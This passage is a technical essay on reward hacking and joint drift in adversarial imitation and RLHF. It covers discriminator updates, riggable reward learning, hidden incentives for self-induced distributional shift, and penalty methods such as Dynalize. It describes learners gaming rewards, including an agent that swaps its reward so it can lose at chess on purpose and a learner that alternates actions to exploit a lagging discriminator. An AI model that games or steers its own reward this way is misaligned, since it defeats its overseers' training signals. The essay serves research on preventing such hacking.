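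Joint drift differs from hacking a fixed reward. Training on a fixed learned reward almost always raises that reward, but true performance improves only for a while and then often declines, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Retraining the reward on the learner's latest behaviour can expose the problem. In joint drift, even the retrained reward scores the behaviour well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes adaptation to an unchanged scorer from co-adaptation, and cautions that a defence against one may not control the other.

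| Failure | Learned reward during training | Performance on the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a fixed reward | Keeps rising | Improves, then often declines |
| Unstable joint training | Swings or collapses | Swings or collapses |
| Joint drift | Settles | Stalls or declines |

### Why a reward that keeps learning should be hard to hack

In the frozen-discriminator test, a language model learned to write overlong responses, and updating the discriminator prevented this. The general argument for updating has seven steps:

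1. The demonstrations show what the demonstrator intended, and they stay the same throughout training. They are the anchor.
2. A learner that hacks the reward does something more often than the demonstrator did.
3. The discriminator's input contains this difference.
4. The discriminator can represent the difference.
5. It learns the difference before the learner moves on to another hack.
6. It still recognises earlier hacks.
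7. Its score for the hack falls, and the learner gives the hack up.

If every step holds, no hack lasts for long, but most of the steps can fail in practice.

The third step fails when the recordings leave out information the expert acted on. Suppose a driver looks over their shoulder whenever they want to change lanes, and holds back 5 per cent of the time because a car is alongside. The recordings contain speed, steering and position in the lane, but not the glances or the cars alongside. A learner that never looks, and holds back at random 5 per cent of the time, can produce recordings with the same statistics. An optimal discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, and more training doesn't change that. On a road with the same traffic, this learner would move towards an occupied lane in 4.75 per cent (0.05 × 0.95) of the lane changes it considers.

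Practice can expose some of these errors. If the learner practises among simulated cars, a collision abruptly changes its speed, which the discriminator can penalise. But if the other cars brake to make room, or the simulator leaves them out, the learner's recordings look normal.

A learned reward can also depend on a feature that only correlates with the intended one. In a grid world from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward differed greatly from the true reward, yet policies trained on either one earned almost the same return. In a new environment with an object that destroyed the goal, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to that object. The learned reward was held fixed, but updating it in the original environment might not have helped, because the agent already behaved well there.

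The fourth step fails when the discriminator has too little capacity. Suppose the demonstrator always drives at 50 kilometres per hour, while the learner spends half its time at 30 and half at 70. If the discriminator's logit is a linear function of speed, its best output is 0.5 everywhere, because the average speeds are equal. A network with a hidden layer could distinguish the learner from the demonstrator.

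Slow discriminator updates weaken the fifth step. A hack works at least until the discriminator learns to recognise it, so a learner that finds new hacks faster than the discriminator learns to recognise them always has one to use. Engineers often slow the discriminator down to avoid saturation, which can make reward hacking more likely.

Forgetting affects the sixth step. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how much old data helps when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, they collected preference labels on the latest responses, retrained the reward model and trained the learner on it. A larger reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied the true score. Keeping the labels from all rounds gave the best true scores, but a sample from all rounds that was no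 larger than one round's data did only slightly better than the newest data alone. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from having more data, and less from keeping examples of old faults.

In the same experiments, the last step sometimes failed. Learners that started each round from the previous round's policy over-optimised in the second round and did not recover, even though the reward model kept improving. Learners that restarted each round from the original policy did better. Adversarial imitation normally trains one learner continuously, so a corrected reward may come too late to undo the learner's bad behaviour.

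### When the positive examples come from the learner

The first step requires demonstrations that do not move with the learner. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *DIRECT*, dropped this requirement. DIRECT stands for discriminative reward co-training, and it has no demonstrator. It ranks the learner's past trajectories by their return from the environment and keeps the best in a buffer. The discriminator learns to separate this buffer from the learner's current behaviour, and the learner's reward is

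$$r^*=\chi D+(1-\chi)\,r$$

where $r$ is the environment's reward and $\chi$ sets the mixture. (The paper's text labels the buffer 1 and the current behaviour 0, as here, but its printed objective has the labels the other way round.)

Altmann and colleagues tested DIRECT in a small grid where the agent gains 50 points for reaching a target, loses 50 for touching lava and loses 1 for each step. In one version, the agent received its total reward only at the end of the episode. With $\chi=1$, the learner trained on the discriminator alone, and all eight runs came close to the best possible return within 650,000 steps. Most runs of the four comparison algorithms failed to reach the target. When the environment gave rewards at every step, plain PPO learned faster than DIRECT, taking about 200,000 steps compared with 350,000.

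Only the ranking connects this reward to a goal. Suppose the buffer instead held an arbitrary sample of the learner's past behaviour. If the learner picked action A 60 per cent of the time in that sample and still does, an optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action. The reward then gives the learner no incentive to change, whatever the intended goal.

Because the method ranks trajectories by the environment's reward, it inherits any flaw in that reward. A simulated driver scored only on arrival time might discover a short cut along the pavement. That trip would enter the buffer as an example of good driving, and the discriminator would reward the learner for repeating it. Altmann and colleagues also warn that a discriminator that converges quickly may treat mediocre early trajectories as expert behaviour, and they consider the balance between the two training loops more important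 here than in GAIL. Their grid experiments show that the method can work when the environment's reward is right, but don't test it with a flawed reward.

### When an agent can choose its own reward

So far the learner has drifted without planning to. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that understands how it learns its reward and acts to maximise whatever reward it ends up with.

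They describe a reward-learning process by the probability $P(R\mid h)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. Averaging the candidate reward functions with these probabilities gives the expected reward function. The process is riggable if the agent can change that expectation through its choice of policy, and unriggable if every policy leads to the same expectation from any point onwards. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The reward is then a fact about the environment $\mu$, and the history matters only as evidence about that fact:

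$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward. The kind of process depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
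|---|---|---|
| The same answer, with banker and doctor equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, but that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best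 policy does.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

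Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can be odd. For the parents with independent answers, it assigns a world where both would say "banker" a reward of 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem therefore doesn't make the chess agent's behaviour any more desirable.

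Their remedy is to use a counterfactual reward: the designer picks a default policy and uses the reward that the learning process would have learned under it. For example, if the reward is whatever someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. The designer can instead use the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent cannot change.

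One experiment used a grid where the agent could fetch money or a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent asked the mother under the default policy, so her answer defined the correct reward.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own learned reward | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
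| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it determines the reward. In the second, it avoids asking because, until it asks, it values the money at half of what it is worth under the banker reward, which is more than the stethoscope would ever be worth. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

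The remedy requires defining the default policy and the learning process precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Whether adversarial imitation fits this description

If a whole training run counts as one history, adversarial imitation is riggable. In the earlier two-action example, the reward for A turns from a bonus into a penalty once the learner picks A too often, so the learner's policy changes the reward function.

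An ordinary policy update raises the probability of actions that scored well under the current discriminator, but does not account for how those actions will affect the next discriminator.

A learner that planned ahead could earn more reward, but only by changing its behaviour faster than the discriminator adapts. In the two-action example with AMP's reward, $1-(1-D)^2$, suppose the discriminator is optimal for the learner's previous round. A learner that never changes its behaviour can average at most 0.75, by matching the demonstrator. But a learner that picks only A in odd rounds and only B in even rounds gets the full reward of 1 every time, because the discriminator was last trained on a round in which the learner never picked its current action. Overall, this learner picks A half the time, while the demonstrator picks it 80 per cent of the time.

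If the discriminator instead trains on all previous rounds, the alternating strategy averages about 0.67 in the long run and no longer has an advantage. Keeping old samples therefore removes the incentive for this kind of steering and also reduces forgetting.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, offer a way to judge when a learner might exploit auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. There is an incentive to cause the shift if doing so would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given ample training, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the task is too hard. In adversarial imitation, there can be an incentive to steer the discriminator, but a policy step that treats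 the reward as fixed should keep it hidden.

In one simple test of whether such incentives stay hidden, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should ignore the next step and always defect, as a plain policy-gradient learner did.

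The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated tended to score better, so copying spread their behaviour, and the agents often cooperated even though each one's own updates still did not account for the future. Cooperation, which counted as a failure, was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

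Cooperation did not always require an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier, and Q-learning attributed that benefit to the current action.

These tests suggest, by inference, when a discriminator might be at risk, although Krueger and colleagues did not test one. Training many adversarial learners and repeatedly copying those with the highest learned reward adds the kind of outer loop that revealed the incentive in the tests. A learner whose episodes continue across discriminator updates can also receive later rewards that its own actions have influenced.

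One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of any change one learner makes goes to another. It reduced cooperation to near its normal level in most of the simple tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but had also changed the users' interests faster and further.

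Applying the counterfactual remedy to imitation learning would mean training the discriminator against a fixed default policy, which amounts to freezing the reward. This would prevent the learner from steering the reward, but the drawback is that the learner could then hack it.

### Evidence from language models

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this problem in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where they call it evaluator-policy co-adaptation. They see updating the evaluator as a remedy for the outdated training data behind a fixed one, but warn that an evaluator and a policy can settle on shared shortcuts if nothing external, such as human preference data, constrains them. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence is less clear than the survey suggests. One of the two works it cites for shared blind spots, by Wolf and colleagues, found that repeated retraining made the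 reward model more accurate.

That study provides one of the better arguments for updating the reward model. With only the first-round reward model, the true score became negative once the learner had moved far from its starting policy. After four rounds of retraining, the true score stayed positive at that distance. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, gives the underlying reason for updating, which is that a fixed reward model receives no supervision in the regions that optimisation creates.

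However, preference labels provide information that discriminator updates do not. Each round in the study by Wolf and colleagues supplied new judgements about which of the learner's responses were better. A discriminator update reuses the same demonstrations, and its only new information is that the learner produced a particular response. The update can therefore correct a reward that extrapolates badly, but it adds no information about the demonstrator's intentions.

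In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a different kind of update. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a fixed reward model trained on human preferences and adds penalties that change during training:

1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the learner's responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage.
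2. It adds at most one new penalty, such as one for starting too many replies in the same way.
3. A second language model checks every response against the current list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The learner, a model with 35 billion parameters, trained without demonstrations on two tasks: replying as a clinical counsellor and writing short stories. The table gives scores on two outside benchmarks, which Baldo and colleagues did not use as rewards.

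| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as fast until a penalty explicitly covered it, so a hack can last until the next update.

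The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the main counselling results, so it might have favoured responses without the penalised habits. But two other judges also put Dynalize well ahead. Much of the improvement was in style, with a gain of 1.14 points for how natural and varied the replies were, compared with 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four aspects. Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have recovered about two thirds of the advantage Dynalize had in counselling late in training, although an engineer would need a reliable outside measure to know when to stop.

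Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model once, adding about 15,000 comparisons that marked responses with the discovered habits as worse. A learner trained on the new reward model hacked it again, mostly in different ways, which supports repeated updates over a single correction. In Dynalize, neither the original reward model nor the model that proposes penalties trains alongside the learner, so both can act as anchors. Its success is therefore not evidence that two networks trained together can correct each other without an anchor. Dynalize also cannot penalise a fault until it appears in the learner's responses.

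### Checks that stay informative

The reward and policy can drift together even when the learned reward is high, the discriminator is near 0.5 and the training curves are smooth. Checks are more useful when they rely on something the training loop did not use.

The simplest check for joint drift is a task measure that plays no part in training. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one small language model both to write programs and to compare and repair its own attempts. Between the first and sixth rounds, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59 to 70 per cent. Its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 79.9 to 77.4 per cent, slightly below its level before training. This was a single run, and the drop amounts to about four problems. The reward for writing programs also came from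 fixed tests, so the result shows the value of a separate measure but is not a clear case of joint drift. Such a measure becomes less informative if engineers also use it to choose settings or checkpoints.

Training a new discriminator can reveal what the original one missed. The engineer sets some demonstrations aside, freezes the learner and trains the new discriminator, preferably a larger one with more inputs. If it separates the learner from the demonstrator on the reserved data, the original may have been too small, learned too slowly or forgotten differences it had learned. High accuracy can mislead, because a strong discriminator may rely on sensor noise or artefacts of retargeted motion, so the engineer also has to find out which differences it uses. If it finds none, the learner and demonstrator may still differ in features missing from its input, such as a driver's glances.

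Another check is to train a new learner on the frozen final reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using rewards learned from simulated preferences and scoring the new learners on the true reward. On the half-cheetah task, giving the original learner more practice between rounds of feedback raised its return but lowered the returns of the new learners. They suggest that the comparisons came to cover mostly good behaviour, so the reward guided new learners poorly.

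In a second test, the agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms. Averaging five reward models instead of using one removed the new learners' failures, but the original learners performed about the same either way, so testing only them would have missed the difference. New learners can also do well with a learned reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that they came close to the best possible performance in three environments, though it recommends training them for as many steps as were used to train the reward.

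This check suits methods that claim to produce a reusable reward, such as AIRL, better than it suits GAIL, whose reward becomes flat when imitation succeeds. Reward ambiguity also limits what passing the check can show.

Human inspection can catch problems that nobody thought to measure, but it works best when the inspectors have information that the discriminator lacked. The researchers who judged grant abstracts had no such information, because they saw only the text. In the case of the simulated driver, a camera on the driver, or a passenger in the car, would soon show that it never looks over its shoulder, which more recordings of speed and steering would not reveal.
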